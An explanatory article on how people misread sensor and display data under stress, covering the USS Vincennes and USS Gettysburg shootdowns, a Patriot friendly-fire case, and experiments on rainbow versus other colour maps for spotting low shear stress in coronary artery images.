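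American and allied ships shared their radar tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. Vincennes first reported flight 655 as 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Aegis computers matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for other use, all without alerting the operators.

Less than four minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and sent a track numbered 4474 for an American strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east. Anyone on Vincennes who still used 4474 to look up the approaching contact would now get data on the American jet.

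According to Kristen Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, an operator reported data for the wrong aircraft. Rogers told Dotterway in an interview that he had asked "What is 4474 doing?" as the contact neared 20 miles. An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the map, then reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at about 450 knots. That aircraft was an A-6, a Navy attack jet. Cox gives the same explanation without qualification, calling the answer true "but for the wrong aircraft".

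The tapes support part of this account. The public version of Fogarty's report lists an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The readout showed a range of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 385 knots, so the jet is an obvious source for the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members remembered.

Dotterway also plotted the recorded altitudes against range. The correlation was weak (−0.293) with the five-second reading included, but −0.997 without it, almost a straight line of steady climb. This confirms the odd reading came from a second aircraft, but it doesn't show that anyone told Rogers about it.

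The report includes no recollection of altitude from the operator who called up 4474, so nobody knows what he thought he was looking at or whom he told. The tapes did not capture what Rogers and his closest advisers did at their consoles. The readout also listed a range of 110 miles, when everyone was worried about an aircraft 20 miles away, so the operator would have had to overlook that figure.

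The timing is a bigger problem, because the system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, no later than about 06:53:40. Fogarty found that Rogers was given correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, and reports of descent after that. If both times are right, the jet may have led the crew to think the contact was descending, but it cannot have supplied the altitudes they reported in the last 20 seconds before Rogers fired.

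Fogarty rejected the possibility of a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That is correct but irrelevant, because the number in dispute is 4474.

### No sign of climb or descent on the large screen

The large screens could show a contact's course and speed but not its altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to select ("hook") it, read the altitude, remember the figure, wait, read it again and compare the two. A single reading, such as 9,000 feet, did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

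Rogers didn't normally use his own readout. He relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to read one, and he had his screen set to follow the gunboats. His main adviser on air threats had a readout in front of him but relayed the reports of descent without looking at it. The adviser later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people making them.

The tactical information coordinator made most of those reports, breaking in on the voice circuit whenever he found a gap and eventually shouting. His own readout would have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused two columns of figures, or called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude. An approaching aircraft's range falls with every reading, so over a noisy circuit the numbers could easily sound like a descent.

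Some of the remembered altitudes probably come from after the missiles hit. One air controller recalled the contact at 7,800 feet and 6 miles. According to the tapes, the airliner passed through about that altitude 33 seconds after the first impact, as it fell toward the sea. The ship's account of the action, sent later that day, also gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, and people who read or discussed it may have come to remember that figure.

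### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty could not reconcile the reports of descent with the data, so he asked Navy medical specialists in combat stress for advice. He adopted the explanation of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening may unconsciously distort new data to fit. The coordinator believed the contact was an F-14 that was ignoring warnings and heading for the ship. He reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter would be expected to do.

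Unlike the reused track number, this account doesn't need a second aircraft, and it also explains the last 20 seconds. But it is hard to test, because it would fit almost any error that made an aircraft seem more threatening, and the evidence for it is mainly that the error occurred.

Rogers thought it insulted a capable crew. Nancy Roberts, Dotterway's adviser, compared the competing explanations without choosing between them. Her *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992) quotes a passage from Rogers's book in which a Navy medical team called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people could all have misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October disagreed, attributing the shootdown partly to predictable failures of judgement under stress. They had read the official report but had not examined the crew.

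The medical team's objection is strong only if five people read five screens separately and reached the same wrong answer, and it is not clear that they did. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's belief but may not have reached it independently. They could all hear the same circuit. Once one person has announced a descent, the others may remember one they never saw, so their agreement adds little evidence.

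Dotterway compared 18 remembered altitudes with the tapes, and the results fit that interpretation. Most of the early altitudes were within 2,000 feet of the true figure. All seven from 06:54 were too low, by about 3,000 to 7,000 feet. So the crew could read altitude well, and their memories went wrong together at about the time the shouting started. Stress, the reused number and the fall of the aircraft could each have contributed, but the surviving evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

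### Whether the descent report mattered

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether correct altitude information would have changed the decision to fire. Crowe thought it "unlikely that this one piece of information would have settled the issue". He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained an assumed enemy because it had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship during a battle, and answered no warnings. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

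Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many, but his actions give Crist's view some support. At 20 miles, he had permission to fire and already believed that the contact was an F-14 and was ignoring him. He held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. Before he decided to fire, the contact came closer and people told him it was diving. Both changes made it seem more threatening, so it isn't possible to say what he would have done if it had only come closer.

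Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis system. He also called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. This is hard to reconcile with Crowe's view that the error made little difference. Even so, Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all judged that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he was told.

### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

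The crew of Sides tracked flight 655 with less advanced equipment and saw it climb. When it was at 11,000 feet, their captain, David Carlson, decided that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. According to Fogarty, he reasoned that flight 655 would not pass close to Sides, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that the aircraft was sending out no fighter radar signals, and that earlier flights had behaved similarly.

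Cox goes further and says that Carlson judged the contact to be an airliner. Fogarty's record supports only the weaker conclusion that Carlson himself judged it to be no threat. Two of his crew did identify it as a commercial flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

USS Sides had also pointed a missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter's warning receiver would normally detect this, but airliners don't usually carry one. The aircraft did not react, which was modest evidence that it was an airliner.

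Carlson did not pass on his assessment. According to Cox, he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than he did. Its radar data were excellent, but he could not see from Sides that the crew of Vincennes had drawn a different conclusion from the same climb. Comparing the two commanders is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was flying towards his ship, not Carlson's, and Sides was not in a gun battle.

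### What the unanswered warnings were worth

Crowe included the unanswered radio warnings among the main problems Rogers faced. Under Bayes' rule, how strongly the silence suggested an attack depends on how much more likely an attacking fighter was to stay silent than an airliner was.

As an invented example, suppose 95% of attacking fighters would ignore a warning and 80% of airliners climbing out of Bandar Abbas would also fail to answer one. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. If the probability of an attack was 10% beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), silence raises it to about 12%.

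Now suppose the crew believed that only 10% of airliners would fail to answer. The ratio becomes 9.5, and the same silence raises the probability from 10% to 51%. Everything depends on how often airliners stay silent, and there were good reasons to expect it often:

- Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency, because he was busy with take-off and was talking to air traffic controllers.
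- The other warnings went out on a military frequency. The Navy's own briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer there.
- The warnings from Vincennes did not make clear which aircraft they were for. They gave a course, speed and position, but not the code 6760 that the pilot had set on his transponder. Sides did quote the code in a call at 06:53, but on the distress frequency that the pilot was probably not listening to.

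The crew had little experience challenging airliners. US ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month, but only two of those challenges were to airliners. An Iranian military patrol plane had answered Vincennes that same morning and promised to stay away, so silence was not a reliable sign that an aircraft was military.

Repeating the warnings added less evidence than it seemed to, because a pilot who isn't listening to a frequency will miss the ninth warning for the same reason as the first. Fogarty counted nine warnings from Vincennes, while Cox counts ten. If nine unanswered warnings were independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.2, together they would raise the probability from 10% to about 34%, but they were closer to one piece of evidence than to nine.

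In defending the crew, Crowe wrote, correctly, that the sensors gave no clear information that the contact was *not* an F-14. Almost nothing could have ruled one out, because a fighter can fly with its radar off, use a civilian code and follow an airline route. But climbing steadily along an air corridor while sending a civilian code could still be much more typical of an airliner. Someone looking for proof that the contact was harmless would give that evidence no weight.

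None of this settles whether Rogers should have fired, because he also had to consider the danger of waiting. Even a small chance of a missile hitting a ship with hundreds of people aboard is serious. But the reported descent, the F-14 label and the unanswered calls made that chance look much larger than the data did.

### Displays for decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a setting that would make the range gate follow the selected contact. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and asked for wider work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

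Fogarty also called for research on stress in ships' control rooms. The Navy later funded a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for most of the 1990s. Some of its researchers worked on team training, and others built prototype displays for a ship's captain and the officer directing its weapons.

One of these displays, the track profile, plotted a contact's altitude against its range and kept earlier positions on the screen, so a climb appeared as a rising line. It also marked the distances at which the contact and the ship could fire at each other. Another display listed the evidence for and against a possible identification and the assumptions it required. A third listed the actions an officer should consider as a contact came closer.

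The first display makes the comparison that the Vincennes crew had to make from memory. The second is meant to counter scenario fulfilment by keeping contrary evidence visible after people have made up their minds.

A track profile would have made the climb of flight 655 hard to miss. It would also have exposed the mix-up over track number 4474, since an aircraft 110 miles away would have appeared far from where anyone expected it. But the second display would not have caught the range gate error. If the supervisor had entered the stray military code as the airliner's, the display would have listed it as evidence for an F-14.

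## USS Gettysburg: friendly jets that appeared as unknown contacts

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets approaching the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman to land. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Several systems that should have identified the aircraft as friendly were working badly, and the people on duty did not know.

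The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times quote much of it. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by an Indian Air Force officer named Shukla, uses it to reconstruct the night almost minute by minute.

### The last two minutes

Truman and its escorts had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to defend shipping against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, directed the group's defence against aircraft and missiles. A commander aboard Truman controlled the fighters.

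On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi targets. The Houthis hit back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. By 21:51 Universal Time, three hours behind local time, the strike aircraft had landed. Some defensive patrols, an E-2D radar aircraft and the tankers, which were Super Hornets carrying fuel for other jets, were still in the air.

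At 23:23 Gettysburg detected two contacts. Within about two minutes its crew, believing they were acting in self-defence, fired a missile at the first. That contact was one of the tankers, descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. The tanker's crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them.

The cruiser fired again about 40 seconds later, at a jet five nautical miles behind the first. The second pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

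### What had degraded

| System | What it normally provides | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply that marks a contact as friendly | Replies out of date, missing or not matched to tracks |
| Link 16, a radio data link | Each aircraft's own report of its identity and position | Repeated losses in the preceding days, and about three hours without it that evening |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from ships and aircraft | A shared track for each contact | Known faults before the deployment |
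| The cruiser's main radar | Continuous tracking around the ship | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, because a helicopter was landing |
| The E-2D's radar | A view from above | A malfunction |

The IFF faults were especially confusing because they came and went. The jets used Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer. A stale reply could leave a friendly mark where an aircraft had been earlier. The ship could also receive a reply that its computers failed to match to a track, which left the contact that sent it unidentified. In both cases, a jet could answer correctly and still appear on the display as unknown.

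Link 16 had come back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone can't explain why the jets had no friendly label. Investigators also listed a problem with the position and identity messages that aircraft send over the link, but it is less clear where those messages were lost. The defensive patrols and strike jets had working links when they took off, according to Shukla, but the jet was reportedly not transmitting when Gettysburg fired.

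One of those reports comes from Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. His essay, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, came out before the Navy's report and relies on unnamed sources. Eyer writes that an operator had received a friendly reply from the first jet before the ship cut back its radar for the helicopter. He says that when full coverage returned, the radar picked up the jet again and someone identified it as a missile. If that is right, the jet lost its friendly identification because of the gap in coverage. Eyer's timing may be slightly off, because he has the helicopter operation ending before the misidentification, while Shukla has the helicopter still approaching the deck when the first missile launched.

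### A fault that nobody reported

The watch officer's logbook listed an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shooting, when there should have been none. IFF failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it each time. Nobody reported these failures to the strike group, whose standing orders said every American unit should have fully working IFF.

The Navy's formal definition of an equipment "casualty" may have made such a problem easier to overlook. As Shukla quotes it, the definition covers faults that a crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A system that fails eleven times a day but recovers after each reset might never meet that definition. Someone who relies on it to make a decision in two minutes still needs to know about those failures.

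The watch team also changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

The label "unknown" was accurate, because the system had not identified the contacts. The crew themselves concluded that the contacts were missiles. A missing reply would have been weak evidence for this even if all the equipment had worked.

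### How little a missing reply proves

A Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that a contact is friendly, because an enemy should not be able to produce one. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, and an airliner cannot answer in Mode 5.

Suppose that 200 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles approach a ship over several weeks. None of the missiles gives a friendly IFF reply, and even with IFF working well, 5% of the friendly aircraft don't either. The crew will then see 20 contacts without a reply, 10 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft, so a contact that doesn't reply is as likely to be a friend as a missile.

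Suppose that faults aboard the ship raise the share of friendly aircraft without a visible reply to half. Of the 110 contacts without a reply, only 10, or 9%, will be missiles. If IFF stops working altogether, all 210 contacts will lack a reply, and the chance that any one is a missile will be just under 5%, the same as before anyone checked. The likelihood ratio of a missing reply falls from 20 to 2 and then to 1. In this invented example, a crew that doesn't know about the fault could give a missing reply ten or twenty times too much weight.

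Observers on Gettysburg mistakenly thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and this belief may have done as much harm as the IFF fault. In the example, it would remove nearly all of the 200 friendly aircraft from the calculation, making a missile the obvious explanation for any new contact. The attacks earlier that night had also made a real missile more likely than usual.

The missing data may have looked like agreement between separate sources. Eyer writes that the same Aegis software was delaying IFF replies, Link 16 position messages and reports from the operators who analyse radar signals. If so, the gaps had a shared cause and, like the unanswered warnings from Vincennes, amounted to little more than one piece of evidence.

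According to Eyer, the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a friendly Mode 5 reply. This check protects friendly aircraft only when their replies get through. He also says that ships under attack that night were expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule is defensible when nearly every friendly aircraft can identify itself, but it becomes more dangerous as more replies fail to get through.

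### The evidence for friendly jets

The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the contacts were friendly. The published accounts describe several:

- The first jet had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.
- Tankers and defensive patrols had not yet landed, so the ships should have been expecting friendly aircraft.
- One operator had received a friendly reply, according to Eyer.
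- Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, Eyer says, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck in the computer system.
- Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, also according to Eyer, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard.

The last three items need more caution than the first two because they rely on Eyer's unnamed sources. The radar emissions would have been especially useful because they did not depend on IFF. *Who Goes There*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, distinguishes question-and-answer systems such as IFF from "noncooperative" methods, which can identify an aircraft without its help. A second method is a good check on the first if its results reach the person deciding whether to fire.

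Around the time of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the group's battle watch captain did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Much of this information was on Truman, but the decision to fire was made on Gettysburg. The two ships had operated together for only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the strike, and many did not know when the aircraft were due back. They had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive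 patrols.

The group also used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander can act unless a superior objects. This saves time in a missile attack, but silence from the carrier counts as consent. The staff on Truman did not know that Gettysburg's IFF was unreliable, so they had less reason to question its targets.

### The captain and the software

The investigators put much of the responsibility on Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, although the released report does not name him. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that watch teams across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting.

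When the Navy released the report, one officer told reporters that the problem with IFF "was not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), includes none of this. It lists poor training opportunities, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, but the same article describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the E-2D's radar.

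The finding against Hodges and the admission about the software can both be right. The software helps explain why the jets had no friendly label, but investigators judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him, including his own ship's logbook, which recorded many IFF failures. He could have warned the strike group and required the cruiser to check unknown contacts with the carrier by voice. Both steps were easier before the attack than in the two minutes after the contacts appeared, which is why the failure to report the fault matters so much.

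But the captain's decisions do not fully explain the accident. Eyer says that the Navy's engineers delivered the software with serious faults and did not tell the ship about them. If so, Hodges could have known that IFF kept failing without knowing that the same software was delaying other kinds of identification. The investigators wrote that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover an accurate picture.

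They also criticised people above him. They thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard if the second shot came only 40 seconds after the first. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, had more time to act. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and training, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

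Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and says the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy has not published any penalties.

### When the machine supplies the wrong label

People on Gettysburg mistook an unknown contact for a missile, but in an earlier shootdown the machine made the wrong classification. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and its operators fired in self-defence.

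American investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. A British inquiry criticised the Patriot system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, as well as the crew's training and rules for firing. Shukla recounts that nobody expected such missiles in that area. The prior odds were therefore very low, and even a fairly reliable classifier would have produced mostly false alarms. The British investigators thought a deliberate pause might have let the system correct itself or given the crew time to check the track in other ways.

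The Patriot's operators made a commission error by following its classification. The Gettysburg crew received no wrong cue from IFF but gave too much weight to the lack of a reply, so a better missile classifier would not have solved their problem. They needed a display that distinguished "this contact has not answered" from "IFF may not be working".

The crew of Vincennes misread accurate altitude data, whereas the crew of Gettysburg assumed their degraded data was complete. The altitude plot would have helped on Vincennes, but on Gettysburg it might only have shown two contacts descending towards the ships, which would have been consistent with either a landing or an attack.

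A more recent American loss may have had a different cause. An F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area, and its pilot ejected and survived. In a preliminary assessment, US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. It is not yet clear whether a weapon hit the jet, and Central Command has not said whether the error began with a sensor, a display or a person. A full investigation is under way.

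## Colour scales and the diagnosis of arterial disease

The crew of Gettysburg had two minutes, faulty equipment and good reason to fear an attack, but people also misread data in much calmer conditions. In a 2011 experiment, medical students sat at a laptop and searched coloured images of coronary arteries, the vessels that supply the heart muscle, for signs of danger. They missed most of these signs in the usual kind of image, but found nearly all of them when the same kind of data appeared in a different layout and colours.

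### From a scan to a coloured artery

Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, wanted to help doctors find where dangerous plaque is likely to form. Plaque is fatty material that builds up in an artery wall. Some deposits slowly narrow the artery, while others can rupture and cause a heart attack. Conventional scans do not detect the second kind, which tends to develop where flowing blood rubs only weakly against the wall. This friction is called endothelial shear stress, and a low level is the warning sign.

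Nobody can measure the stress throughout a living patient's coronary arteries, so the team calculated it:

1. A CT scanner records the heart over several beats, and software combines the images into one volume.
2. A person, with software doing part of the work, separates the arteries from the surrounding tissue to make a three-dimensional model.
3. A supercomputer simulates blood flowing through the model and works out the stress at each point on the wall.
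4. A colour map, which is a rule that assigns a colour to each data value, paints the results onto the arteries.

Low stress is a proxy for the risk of plaque, and the stress is itself estimated from the shape of the artery. The simulated arteries also stay still, although real ones move with every heartbeat. The experiment tested only whether people could find the low-stress regions in the finished picture, not whether these assumptions hold.

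### Two layouts and two colour maps

The usual display was a three-dimensional model, which the reader had to turn to see every side. The team's alternative, HemoVis, shows each artery cut open and laid flat, with the pieces arranged as a branching tree, so everything is visible at once. The width of each piece shows the artery's circumference.

The team also compared a rainbow colour map with a diverging one, in which two colours lead away from a pale midpoint. The diverging map showed low stress in red, high stress in black, and the border between low and normal in white.

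The 21 participants were Harvard medical students with normal colour vision. Each used both layouts but only one colour map. After two practice images, they clicked on or circled every low-stress region they could find in six more. Specialists in cardiovascular imaging had prepared the answers. The results for the separate conditions come mostly from Borkin and colleagues' conference slides.

| Layout | Colour map | Low-stress regions found | Seconds per region found |
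|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional | Rainbow | 39% | 10.2 |
| Three-dimensional | Red to black | About 71% | 5.6 |
| Flat | Rainbow | 62% | 2.6 |
| Flat | Red to black | 91% | 2.4 |

The 71% is a calculation from the paper, which puts the gain from the new colours in three dimensions at about 82%.

Only about ten people used each colour map, so chance could easily have produced a modest difference, but the observed difference was very large. The statistical test compared every rainbow user with every user of the other map, roughly 110 pairs in all. In the flat layout, the rainbow user did better in the equivalent of one pair.

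Nearly all the mistakes were misses. The students wrongly marked a normal region only six times in the whole experiment, always in the 3D view. Students using the rainbow scale were about as confident as the others that they had found everything. They could not tell which regions they had missed, because their clicks left no marks and nobody told them the answers.

The effect on speed is less clear. In the flat layout, rainbow users spent 47 seconds on each image and the others spent 65, which could mean the rainbow users stopped early because they saw less to mark. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.013), but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference may be due to chance. In the three-dimensional layout, rainbow users were clearly slower, taking almost twice as long per region found.

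### Why equal steps look unequal

A colour map is perceptually uniform if equal differences in the data look like equal differences in colour to a typical person, as *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) explains. The common rainbow is not. Part of the reason is lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Suppose a rainbow covers data values from 0 to 100, with its five main colours evenly spaced:

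| Data value | Colour | Approximate lightness | Change from the colour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 32 | |
| 25 | Cyan | 91 | +59 |
| 50 | Green | 88 | −3 |
| 75 | Yellow | 97 | +9 |
| 100 | Red | 53 | −44 |

Each step in the data is 25, but the first changes the lightness about twenty times as much as the second, which runs from cyan to green. People see a less extreme difference because cyan and green also differ in hue. However, *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) notes that lightness conveys fine detail better than hue does, so a small feature between 25 and 50 could easily disappear.

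If the value along a stretch of artery climbs smoothly from 50 to 100, the picture gets lighter until the value reaches 75 and then darkens sharply, so a bright yellow ridge appears even though the data rise steadily. The change of hue adds to the effect. People tend to sort shades into named colours, so a continuous change can look like bands with edges between them.

The colours of the rainbow scale also have no obvious order. Colin Ware, an expert on visual perception, told Scientific American that with a rainbow "you don't perceptually see it as ordered". Red, at the top of the scale, is darker than cyan, a quarter of the way up, so in a black-and-white copy the highest values would look lower than some low ones. A uniform map might instead use lightness values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for five evenly spaced data values.

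In *Colour maps for representation of quantitative metrics in radiology*, Sollmann, Wetscherek and colleagues (2026) display one follow-up scan of a patient with a brain tumour in two colour maps. The abnormal area seems to have a pointed extension towards the front of the brain in jet, a common rainbow map, but the extension is much less apparent in viridis, a uniform map. The data are identical, so anyone who saw a growing tumour in the jet image would be responding partly to the colours. The same risk applies to any coloured layer over a scan, including the heatmaps that some AI systems produce.

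The lightness figures don't predict the result of the artery experiment very well. In the rainbow scale that heart specialists were used to, low stress was blue, where the lightness changes fastest. If the students saw the same arrangement, at least some of the low-stress regions should have stood out quite well.

Two other features of the red-to-black map probably helped. It used red, which catches the eye, for the regions people were looking for. It also put white at the border between low and normal stress, so a reader could spot a low region without checking the scale. In the flat layout, people missed few regions with this map, and those were generally very small and close to the white border. In interviews before the experiment, several specialists had suggested reversing the rainbow scale so that red meant low stress. Testing that version would have shown how much of the benefit came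 just from showing low stress in red.

### Colour-blind readers

About 8% of men of European descent and 0.5% of women have trouble telling red from green, according to *Review of Cherenkov imaging technology advances in radiotherapy*. They have to rely more on lightness, but a rainbow scale repeats the same lightness at different data values. If lightness changes steadily between yellow and red, the yellowish orange at a value of about 80 has a lightness of 88, the same as the green at 50. Someone who cannot easily tell the two hues apart could mistake one value for the other.

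In *How rainbow colour maps can distort data and be misleading*, Heron, Crameri and Shephard (2021) make difficulty for colour-blind readers one of their main objections to rainbow maps. The artery experiment did not test this, since everyone who took part had normal colour vision. The red-to-black map is not an obvious solution either, because red looks very dark to some colour-blind people and could resemble the greys at the opposite end of the scale.

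### Tasks in which a rainbow helps

Reda and Szafir suspected that scientists had reasons beyond taste for their attachment to rainbow colour scales. They showed 180 people sets of four coloured images and asked them to pick the odd one out. In each set, three images were random samples from one statistical pattern and the fourth came from a slightly different pattern. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

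People were right 69.1% of the time with rainbow maps, 66.2% with diverging maps and 63.3% with maps that used shades of a single colour. They did better when a map had more distinctly nameable colours. This is probably because the bands of colour break the image into patches whose size and number are easy to compare, although the same bands are a fault when someone wants to see a smooth change.

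The rainbow might also have led people to see differences that weren't there. In a second experiment, with 60 people, half the sets had no odd one out. Everyone saw all four colour maps, and people were no more likely to report a false difference with the rainbow than with the others. The researchers cautioned that a rainbow might still create false features for someone studying a single image, as doctors often do.

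Later experiments by Reda, reported in *Rainbow Colormaps*, suggest that people using a rainbow scale notice small local shapes less often than overall patterns. Each set of images contained two odd ones, one that differed in its overall pattern and one that differed in small local shapes, and people could choose only one. When they chose correctly using jet, they picked the image with the different overall pattern 87% of the time. With shades of blue, the split was about even. The rainbow did not necessarily make the small shapes invisible, because the overall pattern may have caught people's attention first. Either way, a doctor looking for a small diseased patch could miss it.

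The two lines of research do not really conflict, because the medical students had to find many separate regions below a threshold, while the people in Reda and Szafir's study had to compare whole images. Rainbow scales also vary in quality. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) argue in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* that a designer can smooth out the erratic changes in lightness and place particular hues at important values, so that the colours work like marks on a ruler.

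### The pull of a familiar scale

Before the experiment, Borkin and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and researchers at a Boston hospital. All but one liked the rainbow best of eight colour maps. They said it was familiar, attractive and the easiest for reading off a number. Several admitted that they could see more structure with other maps, but were reluctant to switch even after the team showed them research on the rainbow's faults.

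This was only partly habit. Other studies have found that rainbow scales are good for matching a colour to its value. The specialists also had a sensible reason to dislike a plain grey map, since they took grey images to be raw scans and coloured ones to be processed or simulated data. A grey map of simulated stress might have shown fine detail well but misled them into thinking it was a raw scan.

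Experts may also learn to compensate for a poor colour scale. Someone who has read hundreds of rainbow images might know that the yellow ridge means nothing, or remember which shade of green marks the limit of normal. The artery experiment could not test this because the students had no experience with stress images, so its results may overstate how much a practised reader would gain from new colours.

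However, practice can't reveal a difference too faint to see. It also depends on the colours keeping their meaning, and Sollmann and colleagues found that they often do not. Colour schemes vary with the software vendor and even the individual user's settings, so a doctor who has learned that red is serious on one machine may be wrong on the next. Published images also often leave out the bar that shows which value each colour stands for.

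### Finding a region and helping a patient

*To diagnose heart disease, visualization experts recommend a simpler approach*, a 2011 Harvard SEAS press release, reported that HemoVis had raised diagnostic accuracy from 39% to 91% "in a clinical setting". Scientific American repeated the figures as an improvement in doctors' diagnoses of heart disease. But the participants were students, and none of them diagnosed a patient. The increase also combines the effects of changing the colour scale and the layout. In the flat layout, changing the colour scale alone raised accuracy from 62% to 91%.

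A reader can miss some regions and still identify a patient who has the disease. The more complex artery trees had 25 low-stress regions on average. A reader who found 39% of them would find about ten, which might be enough for a doctor to decide on treatment, but a plaque might later rupture at one of the 15 missed regions. To learn whether better colours prevent heart attacks, researchers would have to follow patients whose doctors used different displays, and this experiment used images from only three hearts.

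There seems to be no direct replication. In the nearest test with clinicians, a team led by Silvina Zabala-Travers at the US Food and Drug Administration used a different kind of heart image, CT scans of blood supply to the heart muscle. The data page, DIDSR's *Color Scale Study*, lists 12 readers and 210 cases, half with a lesion. The score was the chance that a reader would rate a diseased scan as more suspicious than a healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. According to Health Imaging's *Does display color scale affect diagnostic imaging performance?*, readers scored 0.67 with grey images, 0.61 with a "hot-iron" scale and 0.56 with a rainbow. On prostate scans, however, the rainbow did slightly better than hot-iron and about as well as grey, so even among clinicians the ranking depended on the task.

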